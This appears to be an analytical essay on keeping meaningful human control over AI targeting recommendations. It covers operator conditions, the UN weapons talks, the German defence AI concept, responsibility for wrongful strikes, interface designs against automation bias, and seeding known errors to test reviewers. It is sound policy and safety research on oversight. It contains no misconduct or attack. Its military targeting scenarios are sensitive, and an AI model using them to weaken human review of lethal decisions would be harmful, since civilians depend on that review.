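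Suppose the software reports a launch four minutes sooner than the staff would have, but its report takes six minutes longer to verify. Leaders then have two minutes less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues show that this could happen, not that it will, because they estimate neither the time saved in detection nor the time added by verification. Staff have to verify alarms from existing sensors too, so only the additional checking is a drawback of using AI.

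The case for checking alarms is still very strong. If software raised one false alarm a century and a real attack came once in a thousand years (both rates are invented), ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A leader who trusted the software because it was almost never wrong would retaliate on an alarm that had about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

The second scenario is Gaza, as Israeli intelligence sources described it to *+972 Magazine*. There, commanders created the shortage of time. Sources said the army had gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If the account is accurate, commanders could have restored control by slowing down or adding reviewers. Leaders under a nuclear alarm can't do this because the missile's flight time limits how long they have, so they would have to do more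 of their thinking beforehand.

### Four working conditions

In practice, real-time control over a recommendation requires independent information, time, an understanding of the system's limits, and real power to refuse. The children in the truck can change the outcome only if evidence of them reaches the operator by some route other than the software's label. The operator needs time to examine that evidence, and must understand the software well enough to recognise that the label could be wrong. A refusal must stop the strike, and its personal consequences must be ones an ordinary officer would accept. Tracing also requires an understanding of the system, because nobody can properly answer for a system they do not understand.

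A shortage of one condition cannot be made good by a surplus of another. Let I, T, U and R be the probabilities that each condition holds when a wrong recommendation arrives. If they are independent and an operator who meets all four always stops the mistake, the probability of stopping it is

P(stop) = I × T × U × R

If the probabilities of having enough time (T), information, understanding and freedom to refuse are each 0.9, the operator stops about 66 per cent of wrong recommendations. If a faster pace cuts T to 0.1, the figure falls to about 7 per cent, and perfecting the other three conditions would raise it only to 10 per cent. These figures assume that the conditions are independent, which they probably are not, since an operator in a hurry is also less likely to look for a second source.

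### Three operators

Adams, Baker and Cole work at different bases. Each receives the same recommendation to strike a truck parked in an olive grove. The recommendation is wrong, because the truck belongs to a farmer whose children are asleep in the back. All three operators know that the developers trained the software on desert footage.

| Operator | Time | Source besides the software | Consequence of refusing |
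|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20 seconds | A second camera that takes a minute to aim | None |
| Baker | One hour | None | None |
| Cole | One hour | A second camera | A bad performance review |

Adams knows that the label may be wrong but cannot find out whether it is. He could refuse every recommendation he has no time to check, but his commander would soon replace him. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a plainly visible gun, but not to aim the second camera, so his approval is perfunctory.

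Baker has plenty of time, but she has only the label, a confidence score and the pictures the software selected. Amoroso and colleagues point to people's tendency to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is." Baker may therefore become more confident after an hour with the same pictures without being better informed.

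She still has more control than Adams. Because she knows about the desert footage, she can hold fire until she can check again with a drone, if her commander allows the delay. If no drone is available, she can reject all such labels from olive groves. That would save this family, but it would also spare any attackers the software had labelled correctly, because she cannot tell families from attackers.

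Cole aims the second camera and sees the children. He will probably refuse to approve the strike, even if it means a worse review. But suppose the picture shows only a small, blurred shape under a blanket. Cole may then decide it is a bag and approve the strike, because a mistaken refusal would hurt his career. The penalty is most harmful when the evidence is uncertain, which is when the army most needs an honest human opinion.

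The three need different remedies. More time would help Adams but not Baker, who needs another source. Neither more time nor another source would help Cole while his superiors punish refusals. Training all three to be sceptical would achieve very little, since each already has good reason to doubt the label.

### What the rules cover

The American directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the program on Adams's screen only if the program is part of a weapon. The word "appropriate" also allows very different amounts of judgment.

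Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that military practice may gradually settle what counts as enough human control. She traces the automation of air defence back to the 1960s. At least 89 states now operate air defence systems. Designers have given more and more tasks to these systems, and operators often have only seconds to decide whether to authorise force. Bode concludes that states appear to accept a reduced human role in such cases. If targeting staffs follow the same path, Adams's 20 seconds could become appropriate simply because everyone is used to it. But habits from missile defence need not carry over to targeting, because a parked truck does not force a quick decision as an incoming missile does.

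The voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. Bode quotes its commitment that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" military AI capabilities, a term wide enough to include decision support. It also calls on states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training would help an operator who did not know about the desert footage, but it would not give Adams more time.

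#### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so software that recommends a target to a person is outside their main subject.

CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that government experts discussed in December 2025, called for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The line followed a passage on bias in data sets. Article 36 (2025) had already warned against confusing the two kinds of bias, because automation bias could leave people making decisions in name only. Correcting the data would not help an operator who has no time to check the system's recommendations.

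This approach has a gap that could reward an army for adding a perfunctory approval, even though the proposed rules are meant to preserve human control. The rules would cover a system that selects the truck and fires by itself. If the army gives Adams 20 seconds to approve the shot, it can argue that a human has intervened and that the rules no longer apply.

The experts' later draft required human judgement and control and backed this with specific measures, which ICRC (2026) welcomed as practical guidance. States disagree about how much such wording requires. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate states that the wording creates no new legal standards and does not require constant direct control over a weapon. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that an earlier text did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack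 human judgement and control. It was less concerned with whether diplomats called the standard "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

In another UN transcript, the experts' chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require all 128 parties to agree.

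#### The German concept

The German defence ministry's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AI policy that took effect on 9 April, applies to the whole ministry and the armed forces. It treats AI as a tool for supporting decisions and reserves control over critical decisions for people. Staff must be able to check whether the AI's output is plausible, identify faulty proposals and act accordingly. In critical areas, they must also keep practising how to work without AI.

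The concept's most detailed conditions for human control, however, apply to weapons with autonomous functions. People must understand how such a weapon works and how its surroundings affect it. They must also set the aim, target types, duration and area of its mission, and take responsibility for using it. The concept has no equivalent list for a program that recommends the truck to an operator. It does say leaders should learn how to enforce a decision not to use AI, which might help Cole if his superiors took it seriously. But it sets no minimum time for checking a recommendation, so a commander could train Adams thoroughly and still give him 20 seconds.

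| Rule | Legal force | Covers decision support? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | The public text dates from 2023, and the Pentagon has not published its revised targeting doctrine |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Still without legal force |
| UN weapons-convention talks | None yet | No, only autonomous weapons | Two more years of talks |
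| Bundeswehr AI concept | Internal German policy | Yes, but the detailed control conditions are for weapons | In effect since April |

Amoroso and colleagues would like a binding treaty that covers decision support. They regard changes to national doctrine and military manuals as second best, but more realistic while relations between the major powers are poor. The German concept shows that a ministry can make some of those changes by itself.

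### If the software makes fewer mistakes than people

All these rules assume that human judgement is worth preserving. If a system makes fewer mistakes than people, as the software did in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, requiring human judgement may lead to more civilian deaths. A rule with that effect would need a very good justification.

The law may even favour using the software. A News lists feasible precautions to protect civilians among the duties of parties to a conflict. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. A force that ignores software that does this better than its staff could be failing to take precautions. BMVg similarly requires officials to weigh the risks of not using AI, and notes that people can be slower and more prone to error.

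#### Consulting the software without obeying it

A duty to consult accurate software does not imply a duty to strike whenever it recommends a strike. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were civilian, and the operator and the software made independent mistakes.

| Who decides | Civilian vehicles struck | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | 100 | 100 |
| The software alone | 25 | 25 |
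| Both must agree to a strike | 5 | 120 |

Strikes hit the fewest civilian vehicles when the operator can veto a strike but cannot order one against the software's advice. The duty to take precautions in attack can therefore be a reason to keep a human operator who judges targets less accurately than the software, at least when the two do not rely on the same camera.

The objection applies again when the missed attackers threaten civilians. Compared with following the software, the veto spares 20 civilian vehicles but lets through 95 more attackers. If each vehicle carries two people, the veto saves 40 civilians. It leads to more civilian deaths than it prevents if those additional attackers kill more than 40 civilians, or about 0.42 each. A commander might reasonably follow the software when defending a crowded market, but should keep the veto when hunting suspects on an empty road.

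#### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The objection also needs evidence that a particular system makes fewer mistakes in the conditions where soldiers use it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not show how a system will behave in a particular case. The same is true of people, so this is no reason to prefer human judgement in general. But an army that wants its operators to defer to software should have to show that the software does better than a well-supported operator in comparable conditions. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

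Investigators can in principle find out whether the truck carried attackers, and so measure the software's accuracy on such questions, but they have no comparable way to check whether destroying it was worth the risk to a family in the next house. Drinkall did not score language models against correct responses because, he notes, strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. A system could identify vehicles better than any human and still give bad advice about whether to strike them.

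Amoroso and colleagues make a more serious legal charge about Gaza, arguing that an army which knows its system is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and uses it anyway, accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. They consider this a breach of the rules on distinction and proportionality. On its own, this argument would apply to every army, because every army knows that some of its strikes will hit the wrong target, including those its own analysts propose. By the same reasoning, an army whose human analysts were wrong 20 per cent of the time would be in an even worse position.

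Their claim that the army failed to take precautions is stronger. A known error rate of 10 per cent gives commanders a reason to check each name, and they have a duty to do so as long as it is feasible. The duty holds even if the software is better than people, because a person with another source may still catch some of its mistakes.

The objection is most convincing when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. The software may react far better than the crew, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. BMVg accepts that operators may need to intervene less in air combat or at sea than in a city. People can then keep control by deciding in advance when to activate the defence, against which kinds of target and for how long. Asking an operator to approve each shot would do little except make that person the one to blame for mistakes.

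### Who answers for a mistake

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The person protects the technical system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has too little time and awareness to prevent a crash, but may appear to have caused it.

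Adams is in a similar position. His name is on the approval, while the commander who allowed 20 seconds and the company that supplied the label may not appear in the strike's file. The Uber operator Devitt describes is a less clear case. The company had removed her colleague, but she was also looking at her phone, so she could have taken more than her share of the blame and still deserve some of it.

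Drinkall describes the opposite worry, a "responsibility gap", in which so many people and machines contribute to a decision that it is unclear who is responsible. The same strike can lead to both problems, since a court might convict Adams while everyone who made careful checking impossible escapes scrutiny.

The UN experts' December 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires a responsible human chain of command. The German concept is less clear because it requires a responsible "person or system component" for every decision. This may only mean that records should identify the part of the software that produced an output. But the wording should not allow a commander to name a software component in place of a person, because software cannot be questioned in court or imprisoned.

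A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask what each person knew and could reasonably have done. In Adams's case, the commander who set the pace bears most of the responsibility, especially if that commander knew how often the labels were wrong. Baker's superiors are responsible for leaving her without a second source, though she shares the responsibility if she could have waited for a drone and did not ask. If Cole sees the children and approves the strike anyway, he is the most culpable of the three operators. Under international law, soldiers are expected to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a bad performance review does not excuse him. His superiors are also to blame for punishing refusals. The operators' causal shares, as Douer and Meyer measure them, would not show these differences.

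Perhaps only Cole could be held criminally liable. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and Adams and Baker believed that the truck was hostile. The state can still be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Amoroso and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a state retaliates because it honestly but wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. They note that lawyers have done little work on the law of such mistaken self-defence.

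How responsibility is assigned also affects how operators behave later. If following the software always excused them, their safest course would be never to aim the second camera, because then nobody could prove they had seen the children. Always blaming operators for wrong strikes would give them a reason to reject even correct warnings. Holding commanders responsible for the time, information and freedom they give operators avoids both incentives, provided operators still answer for what they saw or chose not to look at.

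## Design and training that keep human judgement independent

Operators can defer to the label on the screen even when they have enough time, a second camera and a commander who respects refusals. Designers and trainers have proposed several remedies, but most of the evidence on them is civilian. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments published since 2015, with 19,774 participants. Eleven concerned healthcare, while five (according to the paper's text) or six (according to its table) concerned national security or defence. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations alone often fail to reduce automation bias, and that getting people to check the advice is the most promising approach.

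### Judging before seeing the advice

The operator at the base could watch the drone footage for 20 seconds and enter "hostile", "civilian" or "unsure" before the software's label appears. To follow a wrong label, the operator would then have to change an answer they had already entered. This addresses the second step of the argument, that people follow wrong advice. It may also slow the loss of skill described in the third step, because operators would keep practising judging footage themselves.

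Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea on civilians in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Two designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Three others forced people to think by making them decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it.

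| Share of answers that named the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced thinking reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. People with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may be no better than having to wait for it.

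Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forced thinking did some harm when the advice was right. The averages imply that, with correct advice, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when the advice was immediate and 67 per cent with forced thinking. These estimates are rough, and the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, forced thinking improves accuracy only when more than about one recommendation in five is wrong. If a mistake made when the advice is wrong is nine times as bad as one made when the advice is right, forced thinking is worthwhile once about one recommendation in 35 is wrong.

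*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a civilian task closer to an official's work. In the first, 150 Spanish volunteers judged three defendants from witness statements. An AI also assessed each defendant's guilt, and in the third case it contradicted the witnesses. About half the volunteers saw the assessment before judging and the rest afterwards. Across both experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging.

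Judging before seeing the AI's opinion has drawbacks too. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists in which seeing the AI's opinion first improved diagnostic accuracy, but also made wrong opinions more influential. Doctors who judged first could cling to their own view, or trust the AI too much later because it had agreed with them. In another civilian study of 40 people, those who had already looked at the problem still relied more on the AI when they had less time for the final decision.

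At 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 seconds of unaided viewing for each would take ten analysts about 33 minutes apiece, which most headquarters could probably spare. Keeping the first judgement independent is harder, because an operator who sees only vehicles the software has nominated already knows its recommendation. The operator would also need to see vehicles the software had not nominated, and showing equal numbers of both would double the viewing time.

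### Evidence and options instead of one answer

A screen could show the truck's route, the footage and the intercepted call without a verdict. It could also list the missile, the barrier and holding fire as options, with the drawbacks of each. Both designs address the first step by leaving more of the value judgement to the operator, and they may also make wrong advice easier to notice. In the icing experiment, wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status information did. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an older flight simulation in which three quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

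More detail does not always improve decisions. In a civilian study that Romeo and Conti review, 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality checked more than those who saw one overall matching score, but their decisions were not measurably better.

Software can also show similar past cases instead of making a prediction. Researchers tried this with 16 orthopaedists looking for fractures in X-rays, and Romeo and Conti think this approach encourages reflection without replacing the doctor's judgement. At the base, the screen might show five earlier trucks that took the same road, including some that turned out to be harmless. That would work only if somebody had found out what those trucks were carrying. All these designs take longer to read than a single answer, and they do little to help operators who have lost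 the skill to interpret the evidence.

### Showing doubt and values

Software that shows when its recommendations are uncertain might prompt people to check at the right moments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students on a task modelled on defence work. On each of 200 missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

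The confidence statements had no overall effect on accuracy. When the software was less confident, students refused more of its advice, both wrong and right, without clearly getting better at telling the two apart. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem among pilots. Those who saw a system's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

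Displaying the values behind a ranking addresses the first step most directly, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether it works. Every student could see how much weight time, fuel and discovery had in each mission. Their task was to apply those weights, so the results cannot show whether people would object to a bad weighting.

An operator with three minutes also cannot settle how much a farmer's life should count. The commander and the military lawyer could approve the weights before the mission, using what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. The operator might then need only one line on the screen, such as "This advice would change if the weight given to striking a civilian were 5 instead of 4." The operator could read it in a few seconds and see that the case was close.

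### When explanations help

The students in the vehicle experiment used the software's advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload when the software showed its reasoning in more detail, including how conditions on the route would affect each vehicle. They could also compare much of the reasoning with the map in front of them.

Other results are less encouraging. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that showing a system's reasoning usually helps people use its advice, but that some studies found either no benefit or a bias towards agreeing with the system. In two earlier experiments from Tatasciore's group, showing the reasoning improved people's acceptance of right advice more than their rejection of wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice matters more to an armed force worried about wrongful strikes.

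In several of the civilian studies that Romeo and Conti review, explanations increased misplaced trust or failed to reduce it:

- Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the software, helped 92 radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. The differences between the groups were not significant overall.
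- In two studies with 720 participants in total, explanations strengthened unwarranted trust. People may have taken the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was reliable.
- Among 1,403 people in a personnel selection task, explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice, and complex ones were harder to process.
- Among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.

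HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine a submarine officer who uses a heatmap to discover that the software has misread a harpoon. The radiologists' results give reason to doubt that officers would usually use heatmaps so well.

But a study of 731 people solving mazes found that explanations could reduce over-reliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This fits the vehicle experiment. Explanations seem to help when they make the advice easier to check against something the user can see. For example, an operator can check the footage if the explanation is "hostile because of a long object on the truck bed", but has nothing to look at if it is "hostile because of its pattern of movement".

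Rosen and Anderson-Samways want decision support systems to keep their reasoning human-readable so that others can audit it. This would help investigators after a strike. But showing an operator several fluent paragraphs in favour of a strike could increase misplaced trust, as other explanations have.

### Reflection Machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools for people who see evidence against a recommendation and still defer to it. One, the Reflection Machine, presents operators with questions about their reasoning before they act. The questions might include what else could explain the truck's route, or what the operator would expect to see if the driver were a farmer. They can also include which values justify the strike, so the tool addresses the first step as well as the second.

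A defeater is a reason that a system displays against its own advice. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the advice, for example by warning that the developers trained the software on desert footage but the truck is in an olive grove. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion, such as a record showing that the same truck delivers bread every Tuesday. Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias. Undercutting defeaters may be more useful when intelligence is old, because a warning that nobody had reviewed the Minab site's entry in years would have been relevant even if the system had no evidence of a school.

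The Delft researchers argue for both tools without testing them, and they acknowledge several limits. A Reflection Machine needs some time, so it will not help a crew with seconds to stop a missile. Operators may learn to give it stock answers, which would make reflection another formality. Too many defeaters could overload operators or lead them to ignore every one. At 1,000 recommendations a day, a question that took 30 seconds to answer would take up more than eight hours of work, so a force would probably have to reserve such questions for the most serious decisions.

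Jovchevski and colleagues expect little automation bias towards Reflection Machines because they present questions rather than factual claims. This is plausible for open questions. But the researchers also suggest that such a machine could point out inconsistencies in the data, and operators might then take the absence of a warning as proof that the data are consistent. Defeaters carry the same risk. Suppose operators catch 30 of 50 wrong recommendations by themselves. If a new tool flags 30 of the 50 and operators stop checking the recommendations it doesn't flag, they will catch no more than before.

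Defeaters could also reduce the career risk of refusing, which is the problem in the fourth step. An officer who refused could point to the displayed warning, while one who approved despite it would have to explain why. Interfaces can reduce the imbalance further by requiring a short typed reason for approvals and refusals alike. This adds time to every approval but removes the incentive to approve just to avoid typing.

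### Training with deliberate errors

Operators who have only seen a system work well have little chance to learn what its mistakes look like. Trainers can show them recordings of the system labelling a bus as a troop carrier, repeating an old intelligence entry or failing to mark a truck full of attackers. This addresses the second step and, if trainees also work without the software, the third.

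Experience alone gives limited protection. In a civilian study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of the most experienced group from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of the least experienced from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Experience reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Romeo and Conti also cite research in which people found an AI's missed targets harder to notice than its false alarms. Since the training in Skitka's crew experiment failed to reduce omission errors, a course should include many cases in which the software gives no alert.

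Telling people that the software can make mistakes seems to increase checking, as it did in the job-candidate study. In a study of 116 people, those who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what it could do. A course that shows mostly failures could therefore lead operators to ignore correct warnings. Trainers can reduce this risk by teaching separately what errors look like and how often they occur. If the system is wrong in 30 per cent of the training examples but only 5 per cent of the time in real use, trainees need to know both figures.

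Appeals to responsibility have mixed results. In the job-candidate study, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a civilian experiment by Skitka's group in which people made fewer commission and omission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to answer for a different part of the task did not help. A commander who judges staff by the number of targets they process may therefore lose any benefit from accountability.

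### A second reviewer with separate sources

In the crew experiment, two people with the same information did no better than one. A second reviewer should therefore work from different sources, without seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's verdict. For the site in Minab, this could have meant giving someone the coordinates and a recent satellite image and asking what was there.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The first reviewer catches 30 of them but also refuses 95 of the 950 correct ones, which leaves 875 approvals, 20 of them wrong. If an equally accurate and fully independent second reviewer checked those approvals, they would catch another 12 errors and refuse about 85 more correct recommendations. Only 8 errors would remain, but together the two reviewers would have refused about 180 correct recommendations.

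This approach requires 875 extra reviews and leads to more missed targets. A force could miss fewer targets by treating disagreement as a reason for another drone pass instead of an automatic refusal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose more checking, with operators carefully reviewing each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. However, if each stage uses the same data, six reviews may be little better than one.

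### Why an override rate proves little

The share of recommendations that staff refuse, which an armed force might cite as evidence that they are in control, could be the same for very different reviewers. The first reviewer in the example refuses 30 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones, which is 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5 per cent.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct advice refused (of 950) | Errors followed | Override rate |
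|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 75 | 0 | 12.5% |
| First reviewer in the example | 30 | 95 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Refuses at random | About 6 | About 119 | About 44 | 12.5% |
| Refuses only correct advice | 0 | 125 | 50 | 12.5% |

A perfect reviewer would override the 50 wrong recommendations and no others, a rate of 5 per cent. A fall in the override rate could therefore mean that reviewers have become careless, that they have become more skilled or that the software has improved.

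Agudo and colleagues give a civilian example from Catalonia, where officials use the RisCanvi system to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials reportedly disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. They may well be rubber-stamping its ratings, but the 3.2 per cent appears to cover all ratings, including low ones that may be more accurate. An official could also reasonably regard an 18 per cent chance of reoffending as high. We can't tell whether the officials exercise judgement without knowing which ratings they should have rejected.

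### Testing reviewers with known errors

An armed force can test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations by seeding errors, which means mixing recommendations it knows are wrong with correct ones and recording what reviewers do. Testers could take closed cases in which investigators established the truth, then alter some of the recommendations to make them wrong and leave the correct ones unchanged. Reviewers know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests.

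The test scores each reviewer separately on wrong and correct advice. The first reviewer in the example catches 60 per cent of wrong advice (30 of 50) and refuses 10 per cent of correct advice (95 of 950). Tatasciore and colleagues also scored correct acceptances and correct refusals separately, so they could see that low-confidence warnings increased refusals of both right and wrong advice.

Choosing between reviewers still requires a value judgement. Suppose another reviewer catches 45 of the 50 errors but refuses 300 correct recommendations. This reviewer approves 15 fewer wrong recommendations than the first but refuses 205 more correct ones. The stricter reviewer is better only if following a wrong recommendation is more than about 14 times as bad as refusing a correct one.

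The number of seeded errors also affects how precisely a reviewer's catch rate can be measured. If a reviewer catches 60 per cent of 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The margin grows to about 30 points with only 10 errors, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

The errors planted in a test must resemble the system's real failures. If testers added women's names to a list of suspected fighters, for instance, a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would look excellent. Testers should also include silent failures, for example by removing a correct alert for a truck from a recording and seeing whether the operator notices the truck unaided.

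Seeding errors in a live targeting system could kill someone if a false target reached a weapon. Replaying old cases on a separate network is safer, but reviewers may be more alert when they know it is an exercise. Testers can reduce this effect by running the replay during an ordinary shift, at the usual pace and with the usual interruptions. They should also keep the proportion of errors realistic where they can, since people who expect frequent mistakes will probably look harder for them.

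The same test can show whether a safeguard is worth using. Two groups of reviewers could check material with the same seeded errors, one judging before it sees the label and the other seeing the label immediately. A commander could also repeat the test, giving reviewers 48 minutes, five minutes and 30 seconds per recommendation, to find the pace at which they stop catching mistakes.
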